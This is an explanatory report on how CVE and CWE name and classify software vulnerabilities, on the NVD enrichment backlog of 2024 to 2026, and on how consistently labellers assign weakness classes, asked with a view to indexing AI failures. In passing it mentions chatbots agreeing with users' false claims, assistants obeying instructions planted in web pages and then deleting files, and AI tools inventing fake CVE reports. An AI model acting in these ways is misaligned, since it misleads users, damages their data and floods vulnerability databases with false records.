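# Can a shared weakness list like CWE make AI failure reports comparable across developers?

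## How software vulnerabilities are named, classified and searched

Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of the types of mistake that make software and hardware insecure, such as failing to check a user's input before acting on it. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government, maintains the list with contributors from industry, universities and public agencies. CWE is used alongside an older MITRE list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gives publicly disclosed security flaws their own identifiers. CVE lists vulnerabilities, which are specific flaws in specific products that let someone violate their security, while CWE lists weaknesses, which are general types of mistake that can produce vulnerabilities in many products. With both lists, anyone can search a database to find how many flaws of a given type were disclosed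 last year across thousands of vendors.

AI developers have no such index in common use. Each describes its systems' failures in its own words, so readers have to compare those descriptions to tell whether two companies had the same problem. People built the parts of the software scheme at different times for different reasons, and how far the scheme could cover AI failures depends on what each part does.

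### Names first, types later

In the late 1990s, every security product came with its own database of known flaws, and the databases shared no naming convention. MITRE ran several of these products on its own network and could not combine their output. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) gives the example of a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network, that let outsiders in if they could guess a file's internal handle. One scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", another company's database listed it as "nfs-guess", and the response team CERT covered it in an advisory about patches for the SunOS operating system. For NFS flaws in general, Mann and Christey found 13 checks in the scanner, 6 CERT advisories, 20 entries in one database and 4 in another. They had no way to tell how many distinct flaws these represented.

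They proposed a flat list with a unique name and a short description for each flaw. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) explains how a shared list reduces the work of connecting databases. Connecting N databases takes N(N − 1)/2 mappings if each is matched with every other, but only N if each is matched with a shared list. For ten databases, that is 45 mappings against 10. The same team decided not to sort the flaws into types because they thought a taxonomy was a difficult problem and saw no consensus on how to build one. Mann and Christey had already cited a precedent from chemistry, where Lavoisier and his colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev's periodic table. MITRE published its list in September 1999, and security companies immediately announced compatible products, according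 to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000).

By 2005 companies were selling tools that scan source code for security mistakes before a program ships, and large buyers wanted to know which mistakes each tool caught. They couldn't use CVE to compare the tools, because it lists particular flaws in particular products, while a code scanner looks for kinds of mistake in programs that nobody has attacked yet. Martin, Christey and Jarzombek, in *The Case for Common Flaw Enumeration*, proposed building a list of these kinds from reported vulnerabilities. MITRE had by then analysed nearly 13,000 vulnerabilities, and its staff grouped more than 1,400 of them by underlying mistake, which produced 290 types. According to MITRE's *History*, that working document grew into the first CWE release in 2006, with material from several commercial and academic schemes.

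Classifying vulnerabilities by type revealed trends early on that a list of names could not have shown. *Vulnerability Type Distribution in CVE* (2006), from the VIM mailing list, counted CVE entries by type. Cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser, ranked first in the all-time table. The buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than its reserved memory can hold, had ranked first every year until 2005 but dropped to fourth for 2006.

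### Who identifies, who classifies, who rates

A CVE ID only identifies a flaw, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. A CWE class gives the type of mistake that caused the flaw. Severity is usually scored separately, from 0 to 10, with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score combines ratings of factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs a password, and how much damage follows. Two flaws of the same class can score 3 and 10, and a score of 10 doesn't show what the programmer did wrong.

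People often confuse the mistake that causes a vulnerability with its effect. MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* uses examples to separate the two for people who choose CWE classes, a task MITRE calls root-cause mapping. "Gain privileges" and "execute malicious code" describe what an attacker achieves, while "missing authentication" and "improper bounds check" describe the mistake. Only descriptions of the mistake help in choosing a class.

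At first MITRE did nearly all the CVE work. An editorial board voted on each candidate and MITRE wrote the descriptions, and together they produced 321 records in the first year. This process could not keep up as businesses used more software. In October 2016 the programme moved the work to CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that assign IDs and publish records within an agreed scope. Many are software suppliers that cover their own products. The CVE Program's *25th Anniversary Report* (2024) counts 408 CNAs at the end of September 2024. They had published 84% of that year's records, and two catch-all bodies, the CNAs of last resort, had published the rest.

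MITRE is still the CVE programme's secretariat and maintains the CWE list. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, sponsors both programmes. Since June 2024 it has also added scores and classes to some records whose CNA left them out. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which republishes CVE records. NIST's analysts have historically added a CVSS score, a CWE class and standardised names for the affected products to those records, though they fell far behind from 2024. A class can therefore come from the supplier, CISA or NIST, and one record may carry classes from more than one of them.

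### The CWE hierarchy

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) reports that the current release, CWE 5.0 of 28 October 2026, has 1,477 entries, 956 of which are weaknesses. The others include views, which select or arrange weaknesses for a particular audience, and groupings, which collect related weaknesses under a heading. Until this release, MITRE called groupings "categories", which users kept confusing with classes.

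MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines four levels of abstraction for weaknesses. A Pillar is a weakness at the most abstract level. A Class is still very abstract and usually independent of any language or technology. A Base is detailed enough to suggest specific ways to detect and prevent the weakness. A Variant is more detailed still and typically limited to one language or technology.

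Cross-site scripting illustrates all four levels. In the 4.x releases of the list, its branch starts at the Pillar CWE-707, Improper Neutralization, which covers any failure to make data safe before passing it on. Below that is the Class CWE-74, Injection, where the unsafe data changes the meaning of a command, query or page that another component will interpret. The Base CWE-79 is cross-site scripting itself, where the data ends up in a web page and the other component is a visitor's browser. One of its Variants, CWE-80, covers only programs that fail to neutralise the HTML tags that mark a script. A developer who learns that a product has CWE-80 knows roughly which function to inspect, but would learn very little from CWE-707 alone.

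Each entry also has a label showing whether mappers should use it for real vulnerabilities. The four labels are Allowed, Allowed-with-Review (the mapper should read the entry's notes carefully first), Discouraged (the mapper should not use it) and Prohibited (the mapper must not use it). MITRE asks mappers to use a Base or Variant wherever one fits, accepts a Class where nothing more exact exists, and does not allow groupings.

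CWE arranges the same weaknesses in several ways. MITRE's Research View holds all of them in a deep tree under 10 Pillars. A second view, meant for studying trends, puts each weakness into exactly one of 22 groupings so that totals add up. MITRE concedes that the single placement is artificial because weaknesses "defy strict categorization along only one characteristic". NIST's analysts have worked from a third view, which contains about 130 of the weaknesses most common in NVD. A supplier who chooses from more than 900 entries and an analyst who chooses from about 130 can therefore give the same flaw different classes without either making an error.

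### One record, from report to search result

Log4Shell is the nickname of a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to write logs. Log4j scanned each message for special expressions and replaced them with values it looked up elsewhere. One kind of lookup used JNDI, a Java facility for fetching objects from directory servers, and Log4j did not protect against servers controlled by an attacker. An attacker only had to get a program to log the right expression, for instance by typing it into a login box. Log4j would then contact the attacker's server and load and run code from it.

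Chen Zhaojun of Alibaba Cloud's security team discovered the flaw. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j and acts as the CNA for it, reserved an identifier on 26 November 2021 and published the record on 10 December. These are the main fields of the CVE Program's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), with the organisation that supplied each:

| Field | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2021-44228 | Apache |
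| Description | JNDI features do not protect against servers under an attacker's control; the attacker can execute arbitrary code | Apache |
| Affected product | Apache Log4j2 from version 2.0-beta9, with a list of unaffected versions | Apache |
| Weakness classes | CWE-502, Deserialization of Untrusted Data; CWE-400, Uncontrolled Resource Consumption; CWE-20, Improper Input Validation | Apache |
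| Severity in words | Critical | Apache |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 10.0 | CISA |
| Exploitation | Active since at least 10 December 2021, and open to automation | CISA |

The score of 10.0 combines eight ratings, each at its worst value. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, with little difficulty, and without an account or help from a user. The damage extends beyond the vulnerable component, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high.

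Apache assigned three CWE entries to a single flaw in Log4j. CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data) fits well, because deserialization means rebuilding a live object from stored or transmitted data, and Log4j did this with data from untrusted sources. The other two fit less closely. CWE-400 (uncontrolled resource consumption) describes something an attacker might cause more than the programmers' mistake, and CWE-20 (improper input validation) applies to a great many flaws. Both are Class-level entries that MITRE has since marked Discouraged.

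A fourth class, CWE-917, appears alongside CWE-400 and CWE-502 in Recorded Future's *CVE-2021-44228* (2021), a page from a threat-intelligence company. CWE-917 covers failure to neutralise an expression that the program then evaluates. Apache's record does not include it, so someone else added it later, most likely NIST's analysts. It also describes the flaw well, since it refers to the expression in the log line, while CWE-502 refers to the object that the attacker's server returns. NVD's *CVE-2021-21341*, on a flaw in the Java library XStream, shows a similar disagreement and identifies who chose each class. NIST chose only CWE-502, while GitHub chose CWE-502 and CWE-400.

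Searching by class can find related flaws that a keyword search would miss. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, the manual for the database's programming interface, documents a parameter named `cweId`. A request with `cweId=CWE-502` returns every record with that class, regardless of vendor, along with the total. Other parameters narrow the results by publication date or to flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. GCVE's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed 6,017 vulnerabilities in this class by July 2026. One of them is CVE-2024-34433, in a WordPress plugin that imports demonstration content. The plugin shares no code, vendor or programming language with Log4j, and a search for "Log4j" or "JNDI" would not find it. But both contain the same type of mistake, so a team trying to eliminate that mistake needs to find both. The results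 depend on how each flaw is labelled. If Apache had recorded only CWE-20, a CWE-502 search that relied on Apache's record would miss Log4Shell.

### Coded causes and learned causes

Log4Shell has a coded cause, because the mistake was a feature that programmers wrote into Log4j. Apache disabled the feature by default in version 2.15.0 and removed it in 2.16.0, and a copy of Log4j without it cannot fail in that way. Many AI failures, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's false claim or an assistant obeying an instruction hidden in a web page, have a learned cause. The model acquired the behaviour from the examples and ratings used in training, and no line of code contains it. The developer can retrain the model, filter its outputs or change its instructions, but these steps often make a failure rarer without showing that it has gone, and the developer may be unable to say which part of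 the training produced it. One failure can also have both kinds of cause, as when an assistant follows a planted instruction (learned) and then deletes files because the surrounding software does not require confirmation (coded). MITRE defines a weakness as a condition in a "software, firmware, hardware, or service component", which does not clearly exclude a trained model. CWE 5.0 lets an entry record the phase of AI development at which a weakness arises, but the phase does not identify the root cause.

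### When counts from different developers can be compared

Vulnerability records are easy to search once each has been assigned a class. Comparing developers also requires that reports count failures in the same unit, that the same failure gets the same class no matter who assigns it, and that readers know what share of failures gets reported. Software security meets some of these conditions better than others.

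The CVE system is strongest at defining what counts as one vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), two flaws should get separate IDs if a supplier could fix either one without the other. If one condition arises only when another does, the two count as one vulnerability, and a CNA that cannot decide whether two issues are independently fixable should assign a single ID. Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code also share an ID. For example, on NVD's *CVE-2021-44228*, the entry for Log4Shell, NIST's analysts listed products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel, Debian and others that contained Log4j. The rules still leave some discretion. Apache's first fix was incomplete, and the remaining flaw received its own ID, CVE-2021-45046, although the current rules would equally let a CNA keep the old one.

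The rules rely on the idea of a fix, which is hard to apply when the cause of a failure is learned. "One AI failure" might mean a single bad answer, a prompt that reliably triggers it, or a tendency that appears across thousands of conversations. Retraining may change all of these at once, along with much else, so a developer may not be able to say which of them could be fixed independently.

People agree less about a vulnerability's class, as the Log4Shell labels suggest. MITRE writes that root-cause mapping is "not done accurately at scale", and it advises mappers to check their choice with a colleague who has slightly different skills and experience. If one company's staff usually choose CWE-20 where another's would choose CWE-502, a chart of the two companies' weaknesses will mostly reflect how their staff label flaws.

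Software security comes nowhere near meeting the condition on the share of failures reported. CVE covers only flaws that someone has found and made public. The rules recommend, but do not require, that a CNA disclose a vulnerability that could cause significant harm, and the CVE Program's anniversary report acknowledges that some organisations still hold back for fear of how customers will react. Totals also change for reasons unrelated to code quality. The number of records published more than doubled from 6,457 in 2016 to 14,644 in 2017, the first full year after the programme handed publication to the CNAs. A vendor with 400 records may write worse code than a vendor with 40, but it may also sell more products, look harder for flaws or be more candid about them. The records cannot show which explanation is right, because they omit the flaws a company found and did not disclose.

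## The backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database, 2024 to 2026

Before 2024, anyone comparing vendors by type of mistake could rely on one outside labeller, NIST. Its analysts aimed to review every CVE record that reached the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), and they chose a CWE class themselves, whichever supplier the record came from. In February 2024 that work nearly stopped. NIST promised to catch up by the autumn but did not, and in April 2026 it gave up trying to analyse every record. The reasons matter to anyone designing an index of AI failures, because a central team like NIST's is the most obvious way to get uniform labels.

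### What an analyst adds by hand

A new CVE record enters NVD automatically, within about an hour of publication. An analyst employed by a contractor then completes four tasks, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The analyst gathers relevant public references, chooses a CWE class for the cause, rates the severity with CVSS, and writes an applicability statement. The statement lists the affected products and versions in a machine-readable format, so a company's tools can check the list against what is installed.

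Applicability statements take the most time. They use standard product names from the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) dictionary, which NIST maintains. If a product is missing, someone has to add it. Some vendors try to write the statements themselves, but even large ones have struggled with the format, and NIST's analysts then have to redo the work. Outsiders send proposed changes to the dictionary by email, and analysts process each message by hand.

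The inspectors estimated that severity scores and applicability statements together took about 80% of the time spent on enrichment. Choosing a CWE class, the task that matters most for comparing types of failure, shared the remaining 20% with finding references. CWE classes were still published late because, until March 2025, NIST's system required analysts to complete every field, including product names, before they could publish a record.

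### How the queue formed

NIST relies almost entirely on one contractor for enrichment. It had reserved the contract for a small business, but a larger company bought the contractor in January 2021. NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that the firm could not compete for the renewal, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General. They needed a replacement before February 2024 but did not have one until May.

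NVD was also short of money. CISA had contributed nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the database's funding, and did not renew its support for 2024. The division chief who oversaw NVD was unwilling to ask for more, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds only after enrichment had been almost completely halted for more than a month. On 12 April 2024, over 50 security professionals wrote to Congress and the Secretary of Commerce asking for an investigation.

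In May 2024 NIST signed a new contract and announced that it would clear the backlog by the end of September. About 13,000 records were waiting at the start of June. The inspectors calculated that clearing them in four months while keeping up with new records would require processing about 6,200 a month. NIST did not process more than 5,000 in any month up to the end of 2025. The new team did not finish training until November 2024, and managers also gave it other work, such as answering emails. But the inspectors calculated that even a fully trained team doing only enrichment would have processed about 5,300 a month, too few to meet the target.

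NIST did not announce a new date for clearing the backlog after it missed the first one. By the end of 2025, more than 27,000 records were waiting, over twice as many as when it promised to clear them. Outsiders had trouble tracking the backlog because, from at least March to July 2025, the public dashboard gave wrong figures for how many records had been received and how many were under analysis.

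The delays reached urgent records too. NIST's analysts were supposed to prioritize flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The inspectors examined 226 of these and found that NIST had not enriched 34% of them promptly. They defined promptly as within one weekday, as NIST had set no time limit of its own. The inspectors also surveyed the people who had signed the letter to Congress, and 75% of those who replied said they relied less on NVD than before. These people had already complained in public, so their answers may not be representative of NVD's roughly 300,000 monthly users.

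### CISA's parallel project

CISA launched an enrichment project, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. Its analysts add classes, scores, references and a rating of how urgently an organisation should act. At first they also wrote applicability statements, but CISA dropped these in December 2024, partly because they took up most of the analysts' time. Vulnrichment was therefore a better substitute for people searching by class than for people matching flaws to installed products.

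NIST made little use of the project for its first ten months. CISA invited NIST to issue a joint statement at the launch, but NIST did not take part. NIST's system could not record which organisation had supplied a piece of data, and officials did not want CISA's choices to look like their own analysts' work. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General criticised NIST for delaying records over this distinction. The criticism is fair with regard to speed, but anyone who studies the labels needs to know who chose each one in order to see disagreements like the one over Log4Shell's classes.

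The two agencies hired the same contractor but did not coordinate. Between May 2024 and December 2025, both agencies performed the same task on the same record in at least 21,000 cases, at an estimated cost to NIST of $200,000. The inspectors counted these cases to measure waste, whether or not the results matched. Records for which both agencies chose a CWE class could also show how often two trained teams agree.

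### The contract scare of April 2025

NIST's problems did not affect CVE identifiers, but these were also at risk in April 2025, when CISA's contract with MITRE to run the CVE programme nearly expired (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). If the funding had run out, existing records would have stayed available on GitHub but no new ones would have been added, according to CPO Magazine.

CISA kept the programme going with a last-minute extension of 11 months, which secured funding until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program*. Meanwhile, members of the CVE Board, which helps manage the programme, announced a new non-profit that could take over the work, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA Lays Out Roadmap for CVE Program’s ‘Quality Era’* (2025). In August 2026, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who leads vulnerability response at CISA, told a conference that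 the programme was financially sound.

The NVD backlog was already more than a year old when the scare happened, so the scare did not cause it, and CNAs kept publishing records throughout. But both episodes began with an expiring US government contract for a service that security teams around the world use for free. Losing new CVE records would have been worse than a shortage of classes, because teams can still look up and discuss a named flaw that has no class, but a class is of little use if nobody can identify the flaw.

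### The arithmetic of the backlog

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). But CNAs published 48,171 records that year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), so NIST fell about 6,200 records further behind. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025.

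New records then arrived even faster. Google's threat-intelligence group counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for the year by 13 November (Cornelißen, 2026, *100.000 CVEs*). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. The table compares these volumes with how many records NIST's analysts could process at their 2025 pace.

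| Period | New records | Enriched at the 2025 pace | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48,171 | about 42,000 (actual) | about 6,200 |
| A full year at one-third above 2025 | about 64,000 | about 42,000 | about 22,000 |
| 1 January to 13 November 2026 | 100,222 | about 36,500 | about 63,700 |

The first row describes what NIST's analysts did. The other two show what would have happened if they had kept trying to analyse everything at the same speed. The shortfall for 2026 would then have been more than twice the whole backlog of December 2025.

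Hiring ahead of demand would have been difficult because the forecasts were too low. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, gave a median forecast of 59,427 records for 2026, which it raised to about 66,000 in June (Salivio, 2026, *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*). By September there was a forecast of 96,000, and VulnCheck's count passed that figure weeks before the year ended.

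One published figure for this growth is too high. NIST stated that submissions "increased 263% between 2020 and 2025", and CISA and several news outlets repeated it. A 263% rise would imply about 13,300 records in 2020, but CNAs had already published 14,644 in 2017, and the usual count for 2020 is a little over 18,000. By that count, the 2025 total is about 2.6 times the 2020 total, a rise of roughly 163%. Unless NIST counts submissions in some other way, it probably reported the 2025 total as a percentage of the 2020 total instead of the percentage increase.

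### NIST stops trying to enrich everything

On 15 April 2026 NIST changed the goal, and its analysts now give priority to three groups of records, according to Cybersecurity Dive: flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it. NVD still lists all other records but marks them "Not Scheduled". Anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular record, and analysts will take it up if they have time.

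NIST gave the same status to every backlogged record that entered NVD before 1 March 2026. This removed them from the active queue without adding a class, score or product name. NIST wrote that it would consider returning to them "as resources allow".

Analysts also stopped routinely scoring flaws that a CNA had already scored. NIST had tried this informally from June 2025, but the inspectors found analysts still scoring some of those flaws in December. The inspectors recommended the change in a draft report that NIST received before it announced the new rules. NIST accepted all six recommendations but complained that the evaluation was incomplete and did not meet professional standards.

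The new rules also make NIST's labels harder to compare over time. Before 2024, NIST tried to classify every public record. Since April 2026, it has mainly classified flaws that attackers have used and flaws in software that is important to the US government. If a weakness makes up a larger share of NIST's labels in 2027 than in 2023, programmers may be making that mistake more often, or the mistake may be more common in the software that NIST now puts first. A researcher could avoid this problem by using the CNAs' classes for the whole period, but those come from hundreds of organisations with different labelling habits.

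NIST intends the April rules to keep the programme stable while it develops automated systems, including an AI enrichment tool called V-etalon. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in August 2026 NIST published 30 questions about how to modernise NVD and invited answers until 13 October. In September, CISA published its own framework, which proposes changes to the CVE Program's governance, participation, data infrastructure and record content. In late 2026, NIST's analysts are working through a selection of new records, and the old backlog is largely unchanged.

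### Records that have no class at all

A record that NIST has not enriched, even one that stays "Not Scheduled" indefinitely, may still have a usable CWE class from its CNA or from CISA.

The size of the backlog is a poor guide to how many flaws are unclassified. The figure of 27,000 covers every record that was awaiting or undergoing analysis by NIST at the end of 2025, including those that a CNA or CISA had already classified. The number with no class from anyone must have been smaller, but neither the inspectors nor NIST's April announcement reported it separately. The inspectors found that nearly 80% of CVE Program participants were including severity scores by August 2025, but that is a share of organisations, not records, and an organisation that supplies scores may not supply classes.

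Anyone could count the CVE records in which neither the CNA nor CISA entered a CWE class. The records are public, structured files that list the CNA's entries and CISA's entries separately, so a short program could do it. The program would have to treat vague classes such as CWE-20 with care, because a record with only a vague class would still count as classified.

Where a CNA had already assigned a class to a record, the backlog deprived readers of a second opinion. NIST's analysts sometimes disagreed with the supplier, as they did over the XStream flaw. If NIST never analyses a record and CISA adds nothing, the only class is the one the supplier gave its own flaw.

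### Why the analysts fell behind

The backlog began when it did because the contract lapsed. Analysts had generally kept up until then, and output collapsed in the month the contract ended. The gap lasted longer because CISA withdrew funding. NIST could have avoided the stoppage by planning earlier, since its managers had about 19 months' notice that they needed a new contractor.

The backlog kept growing in 2025, even though NIST had a trained team and record output, so the lapsed contract does not fully explain it. If that year's output of 42,000 records was 45% more than in any earlier year, the previous best was about 29,000. At that pace, NIST would have fallen some 19,000 records behind in 2025 even if the contract had never lapsed. NIST's management made the backlog start earlier and grow larger, but the rise in reported flaws would have caused one anyway.

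AI-assisted discovery came too late to have started the backlog, but it is a much more plausible cause of the 2026 surge. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives most of the growth. No single project accounts for it. VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing programme, which gives selected organisations access to a model that finds software flaws, with 442 CVE records by 9 November, or about 0.5% of the year's total. By this account, much of the rest comes from many researchers and companies using AI tools on their own. FIRST's forecasters likewise attributed the rise to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no broad decline in software quality.

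The number of CNAs has grown too, from 408 in September 2024 to more than 530 in August 2026. One of them, GitHub, had published over 7,000 identifiers by then. More CNAs mean more reports of flaws that might once have gone unrecorded, whether people or AI found them. The published totals do not show how much of the growth in reports comes from new CNAs and how much from AI.

Central staffing is the explanation most relevant to AI failure reports. The CVE Program had spread its own work across the CNAs, but NIST kept enrichment in one team, whose output depended on one contract. An index of AI failures could avoid that bottleneck by having each developer classify its own failures. The index would then depend on developers applying the classes consistently, which a central team is meant to ensure.

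Spreading the work out does not eliminate it, either. On 30 July 2026 the CVE Program held an online forum on AI-assisted discovery, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. Many respondents to a live poll said their workload had risen sharply and that automation had brought limited relief. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before. Respondents described triage as the main bottleneck, which means deciding whether a report is real, whether someone has already sent it in, and how urgent it is. Open-source maintainers in particular saw little reduction in manual work, while researchers were generally more positive about automation.

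The poll's organisers called it a beta test, and people with more reports than they could handle had more reason than others to attend. A minority of participants reported no meaningful change. Still, the complaints came from many separate organisations, including CNAs that do not depend on NIST's contractor. A larger team at NIST would not have helped these organisations, because they have to check a report before there is any record for NIST to enrich.

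### Whether a growing catalogue is a problem

Some specialists do not consider any of this a crisis. Jerry Gamblin of the security company Empirical Security argued at the forum that CVE exists to name flaws, so a longer list means people are finding and documenting more of them. He wanted the industry to judge itself by how many flaws attackers exploit and how quickly companies fix them. VulnCheck's figures support part of this argument, since the share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4% as the total has grown. But the number of exploited flaws has risen with the total, to 1,363 in VulnCheck's catalogue for 2026. The median time from publication to exploitation has also fallen, from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

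People inside the CVE Program disagree about whether it can cope. Cerkovnik told the Black Hat conference in August 2026 that the program "will find a way to scale". Katie Noble, a board member who leads product security response at Intel, said the same week that she did not think it could keep up, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

Gamblin's argument is persuasive for a security team deciding what to patch, because such a team can safely ignore most records. Cornelißen summarises the four questions in CISA's June 2026 directive on patching in federal agencies: whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can fully automate the attack, and how much control they gain. An agency can answer all four without knowing the flaw's CWE class, meaning the type of mistake behind it.

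The argument works less well for someone who wants to know which mistakes a company tends to make. Unexploited flaws are evidence of that too, and leaving out those that seem unimportant can distort the comparison. A vendor whose products attract few attackers might have hundreds of similar mistakes on record but hardly any in the priority queue. Similarly, an index that classified only the AI incidents that caused serious harm would be useful for responding to emergencies, but it would leave out most of the evidence about how often each developer's systems fail in a given way.

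### Speed and accuracy

The backlog shows how many records a team of analysts can process, but very little about whether they choose the right class. NIST's labels could have been careless or perfect whether or not it cleared the queue in 2024. Measuring how often different people agree on a CWE class requires comparing their labels.

The inspectors ran a small consistency test, but on severity scores, not CWE classes. They randomly selected 72 vulnerabilities and had two of three in-house cybersecurity specialists score each one. For the 69 they could analyse, the two scorers gave identical sets of CVSS ratings only 8 times, or 12%. An AI model was about as inconsistent. The test was strict, since a single different rating counted as a disagreement even if the final scores were close. The scorers were also not NVD analysts, who according to NIST train for several months and have their scores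 double-checked. The result is a reason to doubt that severity scores from different organisations are comparable, but it does not measure NIST's accuracy.

Faster analysis would also not have helped with records of flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from one GitHub repository and found that an AI had invented 54 of the flaws. The records still reached NVD. If an analyst had given each one a plausible CWE class based only on its published description, the invented flaws would have been included in the totals with the real ones.

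## How far classifiers agree on a weakness class

Each year MITRE publishes the CWE Top 25, a ranking of the weaknesses it considers most dangerous, based on the classes in recent CVE records. The ranking depends on the accuracy of those classes, so in 2025 MITRE asked the organisations that had published doubtful records to check them. The review shows how many classes a specialist would want to recheck, but not how many were wrong. NIST has a programme that compares suppliers' classes with its analysts' choices, and a few research teams have measured how often people agree on related questions.

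### The review behind the 2025 Top 25

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) describes how staff collected 39,080 CVE records from the year to 1 June 2025, along with the classes that CNAs, CISA and NIST had given them. A program then flagged any record whose class was too abstract, often misused, or different from the one suggested by MITRE's keyword matcher. The matcher looks for phrases in the description that, in MITRE's experience, usually indicate a particular mistake. The program flagged 9,468 records (24%) from 281 CNAs.

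On 19 August 2025, MITRE emailed each CNA its flagged records, with some alternative classes from a language-model tool, and asked it to confirm or correct the existing classes. By 17 November, 170 CNAs (60% of those contacted) had answered, but their answers covered only 2,459 records (26% of those flagged).

The actual error rate could be higher or lower than 24%. Some flagged classes may be correct, because an abstract class may be the best available choice when the public description is vague, and MITRE concedes that its keyword list is imperfect. Both checks can also miss errors, for example when a description focuses on the damage an attacker can do and leads the CNA and the keyword matcher to the same wrong class. The CNAs' answers could have given a better estimate, but MITRE reports corrections and confirmations as a single total. Even separate figures would cover only the CNAs that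 chose to reply.

MITRE's staff themselves reviewed 738 of the 1,266 flagged records that MITRE had published as a CNA of last resort, often with little information to go on. They also found that the CNA with the most records often listed a correct specific class together with its more general parent. The ranking counts every class on a record, so these parents inflated the totals, and the staff removed them. Several thousand flagged records apparently went into the ranking without an individual check.

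The share of records classified by the publishing CNA rose from 53% in the 2024 dataset to 67% in the 2025 dataset, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). MITRE welcomes this because a CNA usually knows the product and can often see the code, but it did not compare how different CNAs label weaknesses. At a workshop for CNAs in October 2025, Jay Jacobs of Empirical Security distinguished completeness from quality (CVE Program, *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries*, 2025). The rise to 67% is a gain in completeness, which means that the required fields are filled in, whereas quality means that the information is useful for making decisions.

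Among the labels that counted towards the Top 25, the share using classes that MITRE marks Discouraged fell from 10.19% to 5.42%. MITRE calls this a marked improvement and found a reduction even when it counted the old way. But the share using Allowed classes also fell, from 82.33% to 79.19%, while the share using Allowed-with-Review classes roughly doubled, to 15.40%. CNAs seem to be avoiding Discouraged classes more often, but not always choosing the Allowed classes that MITRE prefers.

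### How a counting rule moved CWE-269

The 2025 ranking also changed because MITRE changed how it counts. In earlier years it converted every class to NIST's shorter list of 130 weaknesses before counting. If a CNA had chosen a class that was not on the list, MITRE replaced it with the nearest ancestor that was, or dropped the label if there was none. In 2025 it counted the classes as supplied.

The effect was large for CWE-269, Improper Privilege Management, which covers programs that mishandle what each user is allowed to do. It had 219 records in the 2025 data and dropped out of the Top 25. Another 88 records carried one of its children, CWE-250, which covers programs that run with more privileges than they need. MITRE calculated that counting all the children's records under CWE-269 would have raised its total to 633 and would probably have kept it on the list.

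The ranking multiplies a frequency score by an average severity score, each rescaled so that the lowest value in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. If a weakness's count falls to about a third and its severity stays the same, its final score falls by roughly as much. This can happen even if programmers have not become any better at managing privileges.

Both counts are correct, but the roll-up measures how common privilege mistakes are as a family, while the raw count measures how often labellers stopped at the general entry. The raw count is risky for comparing vendors because one might label a flaw CWE-250 while another relies on NIST, whose analysts work from a shorter list and would choose CWE-269. For the same reason, anyone comparing failure reports from different AI developers would need to settle on one level of detail before counting.

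### NIST's comparison with each CNA

NIST grades CNAs by how often their classes match its own. The process starts after two of its staff have worked on a record, one to choose the class and another, usually more experienced, to verify it. Software then compares the result with the CNA's class. NVD's *How We Assess Acceptance Levels* sets out the matching rules:

- An identical class counts as a match.
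- A more specific class from the CNA also counts if NIST's shorter list does not contain it. A CNA that chooses CWE-122 (heap-based buffer overflow) therefore matches an analyst who chooses its parent, CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write).
- If the CNA lists more classes than NIST, the software ignores the extra ones.
- If NIST found too little information to choose a class, or had no suitable one on its list, the record is left out.

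The score is the share of NIST's assigned classes that the CNA matched in its last 40 relevant records. A CNA that scores below 70% is graded Reference. It can become a Contributor at 70% and a Provider, the top grade, at 95%. According to NVD's *Understanding Acceptance Levels*, NIST treats a Provider's classes as equal to its own and may audit only one submission in ten.

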